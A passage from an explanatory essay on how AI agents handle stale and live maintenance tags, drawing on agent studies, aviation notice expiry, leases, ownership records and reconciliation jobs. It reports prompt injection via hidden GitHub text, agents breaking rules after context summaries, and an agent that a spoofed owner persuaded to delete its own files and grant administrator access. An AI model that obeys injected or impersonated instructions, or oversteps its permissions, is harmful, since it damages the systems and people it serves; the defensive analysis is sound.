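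Moving every tag into the instruction file would give both live and stale tags more force, and Xu and Wu's evidence suggests that agents would keep obeying the stale ones even after noticing that something was wrong. It may be better to put one general rule in the file, such as "do not act against an under-repair label unless its ticket is closed", and leave the details on the label. The rule names no database, so it doesn't go out of date when a repair ends. When Lim and Neo backed read-only settings with a written rule in this way, two of their three models respected every setting. The drawback is that anyone who can add a label can then stop the agent.

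### Live tags that drop out of sight

Agents also fail to heed live tags for reasons unrelated to stale ones, and a careless experimenter could easily mistake these failures for fatigue.

One reason an agent may ignore a tag is that the tag is no longer in its context. When a session gets long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule when the full history was in context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the software had summarized the history. Chen also had a model judge whether each summary still contained the rule, and found violations in 38% of runs where the rule was missing and none where it remained.

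The loss mainly affected rules that a model couldn't have guessed. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, rose by only 6. Maintenance tags are among the most specific rules, since a model can't learn from training that a particular database is half repaired today. In a separate comparison, rules in the system prompt survived, but violations of rules that had arrived as tool output, as labels do, rose by 33 points.

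Adding the rule back after each summary reduced violations to zero. A company could do the same with labels, but a stale label would then stay in the agent's context for the whole session. The agent could instead reread the label just before acting, which would also reveal whether the engineer had since removed it.

Another reason is that the agent sees the information but does not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents were working. In one set of everyday computer tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5% of attempts that a certain command would return the full solution to its task, but it used the command in only 0.5%. In command-line tasks, the models found the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

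The comparison is loose because an answer file is an opportunity rather than a warning. An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating, which wouldn't be a good reason to ignore a label. But the study does show that text in an agent's context can have little effect if the agent wasn't looking for it, as would be the case for one label among the 300 that a listing command returns. On the command-line tasks, the rate rose from 11% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest. Training on a narrow range of tasks made agents better at those tasks but less likely to follow up what they found. Training could therefore make a model more likely to miss tags without rewarding it for defying them.

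### An experiment that varies the live share

To find out whether stale tags teach agents to ignore live ones, a researcher would have to vary the share of tags that are live and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent has to restart 21 databases in one session, each with the same "under repair" label. For the first 20, the researcher sets the share of live labels at 100%, 90%, 50% or 10%. After each job, the operator tells the agent whether the repair had ended, so the agent learns whether the label was stale even if it obeyed it. The label on the last database is always live. The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent restarts that database without first getting a release from its owner.

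A group with no labels on the first 20 databases would show the effect of repetition alone. If agents override the last label more often after 20 live labels than after none, the cause is habituation or clutter. If they override it more often after 18 stale labels and 2 live ones than after 20 live ones, the cause is that the earlier labels were false.

Tian and colleagues found that agents also copy their own actions. An agent that meets more stale labels will restart more databases, so in one version of the experiment a second agent should do the first 20 restarts while the tested agent only reads the results. In the other versions, the tested agent should build up its own history. Xu and colleagues found that when researchers wrote the history and included a checking step, agents copied the check, which hid most of the harm from outdated experience.

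The three views predict different results, though more than one of them could turn out to be right.

| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Stale tags teach agents to ignore live ones | Agents override the last label more often as the live share falls |
| Every tag holds until someone properly clears it | If agents have a rule to ask first and a quick way to do so, overrides stay near zero at every live share |
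| Agents need enforced blocks | Agents sometimes override the last label even when all earlier labels were live, and the rate varies widely between models |

To test the middle prediction, a researcher would give half of the agents the rule and an owner who answers promptly. The researcher should also count workarounds, such as restarting the machine the database runs on.

If 5% of agents override the last label when every earlier one was live, the experiment would need about 430 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 75 runs in each group.

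Two additions would test whether the lesson carries over to a new session. Some agents would save notes after the first 20 databases and meet the last one in a new session with those notes. Others would meet it in a new session without notes. This second group would have no information about the earlier live share, so if their results vary with it, something is wrong with the set-up.

How overrides increase with the number of stale labels would also help show how agents decide. If agents estimate the live share, as the students did with alarms, overrides should climb steadily as stale labels accumulate. If they copy precedents, as the small models seem to, most of the rise should come after the first stale label that the agent overrides. Clearing nine out of ten stale tags would then help much less than we would expect from the live share, because one remaining stale tag could be enough to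 set the precedent.

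## Do expiry dates help?

If a single leftover tag can set a bad precedent for an agent, a remedy has to remove the tags that people forget. An expiry date can do that, because the tag lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. If the engineer had set her label to expire at six o'clock that evening, the agent would not have found it seven months later. But she would have had to choose the time before she knew how long the repair would take, and if she chose one too early, the label would expire while she was still working.

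### The three-month limit on pilots' notices

Aviation has tried time limits on a large scale with NOTAMs (originally "notices to airmen"), the notices pilots receive about changes such as a closed runway or a faulty radio beacon. The runway notice that the Air Canada pilots overlooked at San Francisco was a NOTAM. According to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, countries issued more than 1.7 million NOTAMs in 2020, and about 35,000 are active on any given day.

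ICAO's rules limit each aviation notice (NOTAM) to three months. Temporary information that will last longer belongs in a supplement to the country's aeronautical manual, and permanent information in the manual itself. If a condition unexpectedly outlasts the three months, the issuing office may replace the notice once, for at most three more months. Yet on 1 December 2020, about 19% of active notices (7,079 of more than 37,000) were over three months old.

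Some of those notices may still have been valid. ICAO counted them by age and says the information was either outdated or belonged in another publication, but it doesn't say how many were in each group. ICAO's *Working together to eliminate old NOTAM* (2021), slides for a June webinar, includes a 2016 notice that permanently changed an Indonesian airport's opening hours. A May 2021 notice of a temporary change due to COVID referred back to it, so the information was apparently still in use after five years. It belonged in another publication, but a pilot who ignored the notice because of its age might have arrived to find the airport closed.

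### Four ways past the limit

One of ICAO's four explanations for the old notices is the estimated end time. A writer who isn't sure when the work will finish can add EST, for "estimated", to the end time. The issuing office must then cancel or replace the notice before that time. If it doesn't, the notice stays in the system indefinitely, just like a label with no date.

Eurocontrol, which runs a shared database of notices, checks for these once a month and messages the responsible office when one is more than 24 hours overdue. Outside the United States, these checks found 203 overdue notices in January 2019 and 251 in September 2021, according to ICAO's slides for the campaign's October 2021 webinar. The messages may well have got individual notices cleared, but others took their place. Even so, a few hundred overdue estimates can explain only a small part of the thousands of old notices.

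Another explanation is that offices issue notices marked "permanent" and never move the information into the manual. The oldest example in the June slides is a 1992 notice, still active 29 years later, that describes an Indian naval airfield. ICAO's *Airline Feedback on NOTAMs* also complains that some countries have not moved their permanent notices. Brazil reported a fall of at least 88% in permanent notices after it stopped printing its manuals and cut the time needed to change them from 73 days to 42, although it had also trained staff and changed how its offices worked together.

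Offices can also replace a notice repeatedly. Each replacement has a new number and start date, so ICAO's age counter, the NOTAMeter, counts it as new. At the October webinar, Qatar Airways described a notice that an office had replaced 20 times since December 2015. The office moved the text into a supplement in mid-2019 but didn't cancel the notice until July 2020, so for about a year pilots could find the same text in both.

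Finally, a writer may choose an end date that is too far away. The June slides show a notice about a crane that was valid for exactly one year.

AIN's *FAA Updates Notam Format for Airport Operators* (2013) reported that US notices to airmen with an estimated end time would no longer lapse automatically. The FAA reversed this in *Change in EST Usage in Notice to Airmen (NOTAM)* (2015), under which a notice lapses at its end time even if that time is an estimate. Angle of Attack's *Estimated (EST)*, a glossary entry on a flight-training website, still describes the 2015 rule.

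Despite automatic lapse, 18.9% of notices in the United States were more than three months old in June 2021, compared with 14.9% in the rest of the world. Countries differ in too many ways for this to show that automatic lapse does harm, but it does show that the rule isn't enough to prevent old notices from building up. The rule removes notices whose estimated end dates were forgotten, but not permanent notices or those with distant end dates.

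### What the 2021 campaign achieved

In April 2021 ICAO began a campaign to remove old notices. It held webinars and published league tables of countries, using the NOTAMeter to track progress. Its figures for the whole world were:

| | Three months to a year old | Over a year old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 3,842 | 3,445 | 7,287 |
| January 2021 | 3,295 | 3,115 | 6,410 |
| June 2021 | 3,303 | 2,642 | 5,945 |
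| October 2021 | 4,086 | 2,312 | 6,398 |

Between January and October 2021, the number of notices over a year old fell by about a quarter, but the number between three months and a year old rose by about as much, so the combined total fell by only 12. The first half of the campaign looks better when old notices are measured as a share of all active notices. That share fell from about 19% in January to 16% in June, helped by an 11.5% rise in the number of active notices.

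ICAO's *NOTAM campaign* later reported that the number of notices in circulation had fallen by 30% during the campaign, which doesn't match its own slides. The figure may refer to notices over a year old, whose number fell by a third between June 2020 and October 2021.

According to the closing presentation in October, countries had "chased the statistics" and pilots' briefing packages had not really become smaller. Qatar Airways described one reason. In May and June 2021, one country replaced 41 notices with 41 supplements, which satisfied the three-month rule but left pilots and flight planners reading the same text. The airline's briefing for a flight from Doha to Lagos contained 104 notices and 80 supplements.

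So the campaign moved some information to where it belonged but did little to reduce clutter. It is also weak evidence about learned distrust, because nobody measured whether pilots paid more attention to the remaining notices.

### Old notices with new numbers

More recent counts cover only part of the world. IFAIMA, an international federation of associations for people who manage aeronautical information, counts the notices in Asia and the Pacific each year with ICAO's regional office. Its *NOTAM Proliferation Analysis* (2025) found that 509 of the region's 5,989 notices (8.5%) were over three months old in May 2025. Only six had passed their estimated end time. IFAIMA's *Regional NOTAM Analysis* (2026) found that 488 of 7,571 notices (about 6%) were over three months old a year later.

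The region's share of old notices appears to have fallen a lot since June 2021, when the NOTAMeter put it at nearly 20%. India's share fell from 42% to 13% between May 2021 and May 2026, and Japan had no old notices among its 1,499. But the counts used different methods, and the 2026 one included only notices issued before that year, so it missed any from January that were still active on 1 May.

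Repeated replacement of notices is a bigger problem for the comparison. IFAIMA writes that some offices appear to do this so that their notices won't count as old. Its main example is a warning not to use the distance-measuring part of a radio beacon in the Philippines, which was awaiting a check by a test flight. The office issued that warning nine times between April 2024 and April 2026. Another warning, about lasers in Bangladesh, was on its twentieth notice. A country with no old notices may therefore have cleared them or just given them new numbers.

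These replacements break ICAO's rule, but they have some merit. Every few months, someone had to decide that pilots should still stay off the beacon. If the warning had lapsed silently after its first month, pilots might have relied on equipment that nobody had checked. But checking whether a notice is still true takes more work than replacing it, and the record doesn't show whether the office checked.

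Nobody seems to have a current worldwide count of old notices. The NOTAMeter was unavailable for the 2025 analysis, and when IFAIMA wrote its 2026 paper, ICAO had not updated its database of notices since late 2025. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, still considers old notices a safety problem, and its *NOTAM Reporting Guidance* (2025) asks pilots to file a safety report when they come across one.

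New software won't solve the problem soon. The United States moved to a new notice system in April 2026, but AVweb's *NOTAM System Changeover Expected April 18* (2026) reported that the notices would keep their current format for now. IFALPA expects the international replacement in the 2030s. It will store notices as coded data instead of free text, which should make them easier to filter, but someone will still have to enter a sensible end date.

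### Leases that a program renews

Computer systems have a stricter form of expiry called a lease, which gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited time and is routinely renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes its use for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes, the server can allow the change once the lease runs out, without finding out what happened to the workstation.

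The length of the lease is a compromise. With a long one, everybody waits longer after a crash. With a short one, the workstation has to keep contacting the server for an extension. If it reads files at a rate of *R* per second and each lease lasts *t* seconds, the share of reads that need a message to the server is roughly:

1 / (1 + *R* × *t*)

Gray and Cheriton measured a rate of 0.864 reads per second. A ten-second lease therefore covers the read that starts it and about 8.6 more, which cuts checking messages to about 10% of the number needed without a lease. Total server traffic was then within 5% of what it would be if leases never ended, and the short lease avoided the long wait after a crash.

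The same idea works for a tag if a program renews it. For example, the engineer's repair script could put up a label that lasts 15 minutes and renew it every five minutes while the script runs. Engineers call this regular signal a heartbeat. The label then stays up for at most 15 minutes after the script stops, even if she forgets to remove it. For two-hour repairs, at least 89% of the labels on display at any moment would be live, compared with about 8% if each label stayed up for an extra day. Renewing the labels by hand would be impractical because she would have to stop work dozens of times.

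A heartbeat can keep a label active after the work is finished if the wrong process sends it. Gray and Cheriton warn that an idle workstation may keep extending leases on files it no longer uses, which delays everyone else. If the engineer's label depended on her login session instead of the repair script, the database could stay tagged all weekend because she left the window open after finishing the repair.

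### A holder that doesn't know its lease has ended

A well-known danger of leases is that a holder may keep using one after it has expired on the server, because the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast. The opposite errors only create extra messages, so Gray and Cheriton have the holder stop slightly early to allow for message delays and differences between clocks. A long pause can also make a holder overrun its lease. The repair script might confirm that its lease is valid, freeze for 20 minutes, then resume without checking again.

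The usual remedy is to number each lease and have the resource check the number, which engineers call a fencing token. Suppose the repair script freezes while holding lease 33. The lease expires, the agent takes lease 34, and the database records that it has received a request with number 34. When the script resumes and tries to write its next change with number 33, the database rejects the write because it has already received a higher number. This protection doesn't depend on the script keeping track of time correctly.

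This is a lock rather than a tag, and it needs a database that checks the number on every request. The token stops the late script from interfering with the agent's work, but it doesn't stop the agent from using lease 34 to restart a half-repaired database, which could ruin the unfinished changes.

### Alert silences end with a noise

Some monitoring software requires notices to have an end time. Alertmanager, which passes alerts from the monitoring system Prometheus to the people on call, lets an engineer silence certain alerts while she works. Each silence needs a start time, an end time, an author and a comment. If she creates one from the command line without giving a length, it lasts an hour. Many monitoring products have maintenance windows that mute a whole service between two times.

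Automatic expiry suits silences because one that ends too early does less harm than one that never ends. If a silence expires before the repair is finished, the alerts start again and someone's phone rings. That is annoying, but it exposes the mistake, and the engineer can add another hour. If the silence had no expiry and the engineer forgot it, a real fault could go unnoticed for months.

By contrast, when a tag meant to keep people off a database expires too early, no alarm goes off and the database looks available.

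### A two-hour tag on a three-hour repair

Suppose the engineer starts a repair at 14:00 and expects to finish by 16:00. The repair takes until 17:00, and an agent with orders to restart the database arrives at 16:30.

If the label expires silently, the agent finds an untagged database and restarts it in the middle of the repair, even though it has obeyed every tag it could see. With a heartbeat, the label is still there at 16:30 because the repair script is still running. In a third design, the label stays up after 16:00 but changes from "keep off" to "overdue, ask the owner", so the agent messages the engineer and learns that she needs another half-hour.

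The designs also behave differently if the repair ends early or breaks down. The table is based on an agent that always arrives at 16:30, an engineer who replies within ten minutes, and a heartbeat label that expires 15 minutes after its last renewal.

| What happened to the repair | Silent lapse at 16:00 | Heartbeat | "Ask the owner" from 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs until 17:00 | Agent restarts the database mid-repair | Agent sees the label and waits | Agent asks and waits |
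| It ended at 15:00, and the engineer forgot the label | Agent restarts safely | Label gone by 15:15, so agent restarts safely | Agent asks, then restarts safely by 16:40 |
| The script crashed at 16:10 with the repair half done | Agent restarts a half-repaired database | Label gone by 16:25, so agent restarts a half-repaired database | Agent asks and leaves the database alone |

A heartbeat shows whether a program is running, not whether the database is safe to restart. In the last row, the script has stopped because something went wrong, so the label disappears when it is most needed. The company can avoid this by combining the designs so that a missed heartbeat changes the label to "ask the owner" instead of removing it. The script would delete the label only after it had finished and tested the database.

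Whether asking is better than letting a label lapse silently depends on how often repairs overrun and how much damage a restart would do. In the earlier example, restarting a database under repair does 200 hours of damage and asking takes ten minutes, so asking is better if work is still under way for more than one in 1,200 of the labels that reach their end time. Few teams estimate their repairs accurately enough to stay below that rate. For a test database where the damage is only half an hour, asking is better only if more than a third of repairs overrun.

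The engineer could make overruns rarer by writing "until tomorrow" on a two-hour job, but the label would then usually be stale for most of the day. An "ask the owner" date removes much of the reason to pad the estimate. If she guesses too short, she gets a message instead of a wrecked database, so she can write down how long she actually expects the job to take.

### Whether agents notice the time

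An expiry date helps an agent only if the agent compares it with the current time. Models have no built-in sense of how long they have been waiting. An agent might list the databases at 13:50, see no label, and ask its operator for permission to restart one. The engineer then labels that database at 14:00, and the operator approves the restart at 14:30. The agent may restart the database without checking for labels again, and an expiry date on the label would not prevent that.

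Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how well models judge when information is too old to rely on. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate conversations from examples they had written, and kept 1,864 after filtering. In each, the user's last question concerns something the agent has already looked up or done. The topics ranged from share prices to published regulations. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear answer.

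The test covered 18 models, and guessing would score 50%. Without times on the messages, the best model scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because it couldn't tell how long the gap was. With times, no model passed 65%. Most models looked things up more often when they could see the times, including when people thought it unnecessary. Models also checked more in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed.

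The models apparently could read the times but seldom used them. Six Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training on some of the conversations produced large gains in small open models.

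All of these models are old, and current ones may do much better. The test also measured whether the models agreed with people's preferences about looking things up, not whether they followed an expiry date. A label marked "until 16:00" is more explicit than a gap between two messages.

Two of the 2026 studies discussed earlier give some reason to doubt that newer agents have solved the problem. In both Nakayashiki's test of inherited notes and Xu and colleagues' test of changed services, agents made little use of the dates they were given. Neither study tested a tag with an end time, so it is still unknown how often an agent would misread one.

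It would be safer for the company's software to compare the expiry time with the current time. Cheng and colleagues found that even telling models the length of the gap brought little improvement, so a line such as "expired 30 minutes ago" might not be enough. The tool that lists the databases could instead print an instruction, such as "Repair overdue. Ask the owner before restarting," so the agent doesn't have to work out what half an hour means for a database repair. The software should also store the time zone, since an agent on a server in another country could easily misread "16:00" by several hours.

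### Which tags can lapse

A tag can safely expire without notice if the reason for it ends at a set time. If managers forbid changes to the website until nine o'clock on Monday, the freeze ends then because they chose that time. Anyone who wants it to last longer has to announce a new one.

Expiry is also acceptable when a premature lapse does little harm or is quickly noticed, as with an alert silence or a label on a test database. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, can let its experimental settings expire for much the same reason. A heartbeat label can lapse too if the job leaves everything in order whenever it stops. For example, if a program that only reads the database to make a backup crashes, the database is no worse off and someone can run the backup again.

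A tag should not expire silently when it marks a hazard that lasts until someone fixes it. The half-moved database doesn't become safe on a certain date, and neither does a radio beacon that still needs its test flight. OSHA's refusal to set a maximum time for locks also makes sense, because a machine with its guard off is as dangerous in the second year as on the first day.

A date still helps on these tags, as long as it prompts people to ask about the tag and the warning stays in place after the date passes. If the team that ran out of money had put "ask us after 1 March" on its half-moved database, someone might have asked in the spring, while the people who knew which files had moved still worked there.

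## Do named owners help?

A note such as "Ask us after 1 March" helps only if the reader can work out who "us" is and reach one of them. An owner field on the tag can serve three separate purposes: it can give the reader someone to ask about the work, make someone answerable for clearing the tag, and identify who may authorize its removal.

The worker named on a factory tag normally knows whether the repair worked, is responsible for removing the tag, and has the authority to lift the block. OSHA has a procedure for when that worker is absent. In a software company, these roles can easily fall to different people. The engineer knows whether her repair worked, her team lead may be responsible for removing old labels, and only the database manager may have the authority to lift a block. If the owner field lists only the engineer, a reader has to guess which of these roles she has.

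### How owner records go out of date

*Ownership at Large* (2020), which describes a system at Facebook that suggests new owners for millions of files, data tables and settings, reports that the most suitable owner changes as companies reorganize and people change jobs. If one engineer in five leaves or changes teams each year, the names on seven-month-old tags are still right 88% of the time, but those on five-year-old tags only 33%. So the names are least reliable on the oldest tags, which are the ones people most need to ask about. Naming two engineers raises the chance that at least one is still on the team after five years to 55% if they leave independently, but a reorganization may move both at once.

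Some tags never had a usable name. If several engineers share an administrator account, the log shows only the account, and if a deployment program added the tag, the log shows only the program. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*. Nobody at the company they studied used the standard owner and team labels.

Counts of cloud resources with an outdated owner are hard to find, but code has a close equivalent. A GitHub project can keep a CODEOWNERS file that lists who is responsible for which files, and GitHub then asks those people to review changes. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found that 79% of the individuals in such files were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. This doesn't show that the entries are outdated, since a project may want a reviewer who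 writes little code. But the researchers looked more closely at ten of these less active owners, and three had contributed no code and had neither proposed nor reviewed a change from 2022 to 2024. Ten people are too few to estimate a rate, and the sample excluded the most frequent contributors.

The researchers also looked at the latest accepted change to an owned file in each of 162 projects. In about 40% of the projects, an owner had reviewed, approved or merged that change. The true figure may be higher, because some of the other reviewers may have belonged to teams that own the files, and GitHub doesn't publish team membership.

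### What changes when someone is named

Naming people as owners seems to make them do more. In the year after projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file, the named owners did 26% more reviewing per proposed change than in the year before, and 36% more approving and merging. Total reviewing per change stayed about the same, so most of the owners' extra reviewing was work that other people would otherwise have done.

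Even moving the work to a particular person would help with stale tags, because often nobody is responsible for clearing them. However, GitHub automatically sends each owner a request, so Lulla and colleagues can't separate the effect of the name from that of the request. They also had no comparison group of projects without the file. A name on a cloud label doesn't notify anyone, so it may help much less.

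### Chromium's flags

The Chromium browser project assigns both owners and expiry dates to its flags, which are experimental settings that users can switch on and off. According to Chromium's *Chrome Flag Ownership*, there were about 600 flags when the project began to require owners, and many were obsolete. Developers often had to keep old code because users could still reach it through a flag. The project set every existing flag to expire about six months later and asked teams to claim the ones they still needed. Any flag without an owner by then would return to its default setting and disappear from the settings page.

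Under Chromium's current rules, a flag's owner can be a person, a mailing list or a file that lists a team's members. Chromium recommends naming the one or two engineers who know the most about the flag together with their whole team, so that somebody sees the notice when the flag expires. The most common mistake in listing an owner is to enter a bare username, which the software treats as an address at chromium.org even if the person's address is at google.com. Notices also bounce from mailing lists that accept messages only from members.

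Each flag expires at a milestone, which is a numbered version of the browser. Under Chromium's expiry rules, a flag set to expire at 120 still works in version 120. In versions 121 and 122 it has expired, but users can temporarily bring it back. From version 123 on, users can no longer bring it back.

An owner who needs more time can move the date, but can't abolish it alone. Any developer on the project may approve changes to the file of owners and dates, but the flags team controls a second file, which lists the flags that may stay forever, according to that file's opening comment (Chromium, 2019). The project has therefore separated the third job, authorizing an exception, from the other two. These rules don't seem to stop an owner from moving the date repeatedly, much as some aviation offices replace old notices with new ones.

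A case from October 2023 shows why the team's address matters. An automatic message about an expired networking flag went to a team's mailing list, and a developer noticed that the person who had added the flag no longer worked on it. The team passed the job to the colleague who knew the most about the flag, and he removed it 11 days after the message (Chromium, 2023). The response was faster in January 2024, when a developer assigned a similar message to the flag's owner within minutes. The same developer removed four expired media flags the next day and extended two others (Chromium, 2024). Nobody seems to have counted how many of these messages go unanswered.

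Owners can also leave the job half done. *Cleanup abandoned flags* (Ambard, January 2026) reported about 170 expired flags that were gone from the browser but still had entries in the file of owners and dates. Ambard offered to email all the owners and give them a week to object, but a colleague replied that there was no need if the flags were really unused. Yet Ambard's first attempt had wrongly included a flag that was still in use, a mistake an owner might have caught.

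Chromium doesn't seem to publish how many flags it has removed since it began requiring owners. An older drive covered command-line flags, a separate set of options. Kasting (2014), in *Command-line flag removal status, and how you can help*, reported that the drive had cut the number of these flags from over 1,000 to 912, with another 179 marked for removal. The drive aimed both to find owners and to remove as many flags as possible, so we can't tell how much the owners contributed.

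Chromium can remove a flag that nobody claims because every flag has a default to fall back on. A partly migrated database has no safe default, so if its owner has left, the company needs to find a new owner.

### A person, a team or a rota

| Owner on the tag | Best at | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Knowing whether the work is finished | Sleeps, goes on holiday, changes jobs |
| Team mailing list | Receiving reminders after one member leaves | Each member may leave it to the others, and a reorganization may abolish the team |
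| On-call rota | Making a decision at any hour | The person on call may know nothing about the repair |

Each kind of owner has different weaknesses, so a tag on an important database should list an engineer who can answer questions, her team's address for reminders, and the on-call rota, whose members have authority to clear the tag. A renamed team can forward mail from its old address, and a scheduled program can check the names against the staff directory.

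If the tag has no usable name, an agent may be able to find someone. Gilat and colleagues at Sola Security built a system of agents that searches tickets, code history and staff directories for people connected with a cloud resource. In a test on 100 resources at one company, it found at least one person with a confirmed connection for 99 of them, at about $0.63 per resource. Claude Code, given read-only access to the company's systems and no other help, did so for 89.

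The specialised system and Claude Code differed most on resources with nobody's name on them. Together they found 123 people who had worked directly on such resources, of whom the specialised system found 117 and Claude Code found 47. The results come from a single company, and nobody knows how many owners both systems missed. The company's log of cloud activity went back only 90 days, so it couldn't be used to find out who had added a label seven months earlier.

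A search like this gives the operator someone to ask. A colleague who once changed the database's settings may remember the repair, but that doesn't give her the right to clear the tag.

### Forged and mistaken names

On AWS, anyone with permission to edit a database's tags can type the engineer's name into one. A forged "under repair" tag delays work, but a forged "repair finished" message can wreck a database, so a company should demand more proof that a repair is finished than that one is under way.

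Some agents already post tags for one another in public. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but agents receive. They confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI agents. Only 43 were attacks, while two-thirds were projects' messages to their own agents. In one project, an agent about to start on an issue posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the first claim wins. The claim works as a maintenance tag, and anyone who can comment on the issue can post one. When the researchers rechecked 200 such messages in November 2026, 195 were still in place.

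Nakibly and Babo advise checking who wrote a marker before acting on it, for example against a list of trusted accounts. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only the project's maintainers can set. The danger so far is mostly potential. They found 47 markers in ten projects that recorded an approval or a skipped check, but saw no attacker copy a marker that a project really used. They didn't examine whether the projects' software checks authors. They also replayed the 43 attacks against five models. Four models carried out none. The smallest carried out eight at least in part, including half of the attacks that tried to fake an agent's verdict (four of eight).

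Mistakes about authorship may be more common than forgery. Of the hidden texts that passed the study's automatic filters, 60% came entirely from the projects' own templates. GitHub copies a template into each new issue under the name of whoever opens it, so a simple author check would identify the wrong person. A label copied from a snapshot could likewise name the engineer as the owner of a repair on a database she has never touched.

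Agents can also be wrong about who is speaking to them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, chat accounts and control of their own machines. One researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused his requests. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him as Chris, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave him administrator access.

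Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a reliable model of whom they served. The agents' instructions named the owner, but the agents had no sure way to verify who that was, and they tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The study collected striking cases and didn't measure how often agents fail. The deceived agent also ran on Kimi K2.5, which newer models have overtaken. Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would have helped in this case. Having the company's software check the ID before it passes on a release would be safer still, because the check wouldn't depend on the agent remembering to do it.

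### A tag at 3 a.m.

Suppose the orders database stops responding at 3 a.m. and the agent finds the seven-month-old "under repair" label, this time with the engineer's name and a ticket number. The engineer may be asleep, or she may have left the company in the spring.

The agent should read the ticket, look up the tag's named owner in the staff directory and message her. It shouldn't rely on contact details from the tag, because a forger could have supplied his own. If she has left or doesn't answer, the agent should contact a deputy whom the company has authorized to clear tags in her place.

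The agent's next step depends on how urgent the problem is, whether it can undo the action, and whether a deputy answers. It should judge urgency from system data, such as the number of orders failing each minute, and not from the tone of a request. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher with no right to the information told an agent that time was running out and got a list of 124 emails.

A restart may be impossible to undo if the data is half moved. Holding new orders in a queue doesn't change the database, and the agent can undo the hold in a minute.

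| Situation | A deputy answers | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| The work can wait until morning | No need to wake the deputy. Message the engineer's team and leave the database alone | Do the same |
| Orders are failing, and a queue would save them | Start the queue, then ask the deputy about the restart | Start the queue, keep calling, and don't restart |
| Orders are failing, and only a restart would help | The deputy checks the database and decides | Keep calling managers, and don't restart unless the company has approved it in advance |

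In the last cell, the company could lose five hours of orders over a label that is probably stale. An operator might reasonably risk ignoring the label, but an agent shouldn't, because the label is blocking the agent's own task.

The company can choose beforehand. For a test database that anyone can rebuild, it might allow a restart after 30 minutes without an answer. For the orders database, it should pay for a rota, because a deputy who answers in half an hour saves four and a half of the five hours.

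If the engineer has left while the data is only half moved, the agent can search the ticket and code history for colleagues who worked on the move. They can tell the deputy which files to check. If the work is still unfinished in the morning, somebody should put a current owner's name on the label.

Now suppose a message saying "All done, go ahead" arrives at 3:20 from an account with the engineer's name. The company's software should check the account's ID against the staff directory. Even if it matches, the deputy should check the database for unfinished changes, because the engineer has just woken up and may be thinking of a different repair. If the deputy clears the label, the agent should record who authorized it and when, and tell the engineer.

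## Do reconciliation jobs help?

A reconciliation job is a scheduled program that compares each maintenance tag with evidence of the work, then clears the tags that don't match or flags them for review. Without one, a deputy may have to clear a seven-month-old tag at 3 a.m. that someone could have cleared during the day months earlier. Unlike an expiry date, the job doesn't require the engineer to do anything extra when she writes the tag, so it can also handle the old tags a company already has.

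### What the job does

1. List every tag, with its text, the resource it is on and the date it appeared.
2. Gather evidence about each one. Is its ticket still open? Has anyone logged in to the resource or changed it recently? Does the owner still work on that team? Does the resource itself show unfinished changes?
3. Sort the tags into live, stale and unclear.
4. Keep the live tags, clear the stale ones, and ask an owner or deputy about the unclear ones.
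5. Log every removal with the tag's full text, the evidence and the time, so that someone can put the tag back.

Any one piece of evidence can be misleading. A job that checked only logins and recent changes would classify the half-moved database as abandoned, and only the state of its data would show that the tag still applies. The job should therefore clear a tag only when it has evidence that the work was finished. If it finds only a lack of activity, it should ask whether the work is finished.

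Even a closed ticket may not mean the problem was fixed, because an automated account may have closed it. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) found that automated accounts closed nearly three-quarters of the accessibility reports about Claude Code, and only 11.3% of its closed reports had the status "completed". For GitHub's Copilot, people closed most of the reports, and 66.0% of closed reports had that status. A job that reads tickets should check who closed them and why.

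The job should also reread each tag just before clearing it, in case the engineer has started a new repair. The log helps when someone notices a mistake quickly, but restoring the tag doesn't undo a restart that happened while it was gone.

### Two hundred tags

Suppose a company has 150 stale tags and 50 live ones. Its reconciliation job removes 90% of the stale tags and wrongly removes 2% of the live ones. That is 135 stale tags and one live tag, which leaves 15 stale and 49 live. The live share rises from 25% to 77%, but one person is now working without protection. The job's log would still look excellent, because 135 of the 136 removals were correct.

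Whether that is worthwhile depends on how readers treat the tags. In the earlier figures, obeying a stale tag loses one hour and acting against live work loses 200. If one reader comes to each resource and every reader obeys the tags they see, the job does more harm than good, because it saves 135 hours on the stale tags but loses 200 on the unprotected repair.

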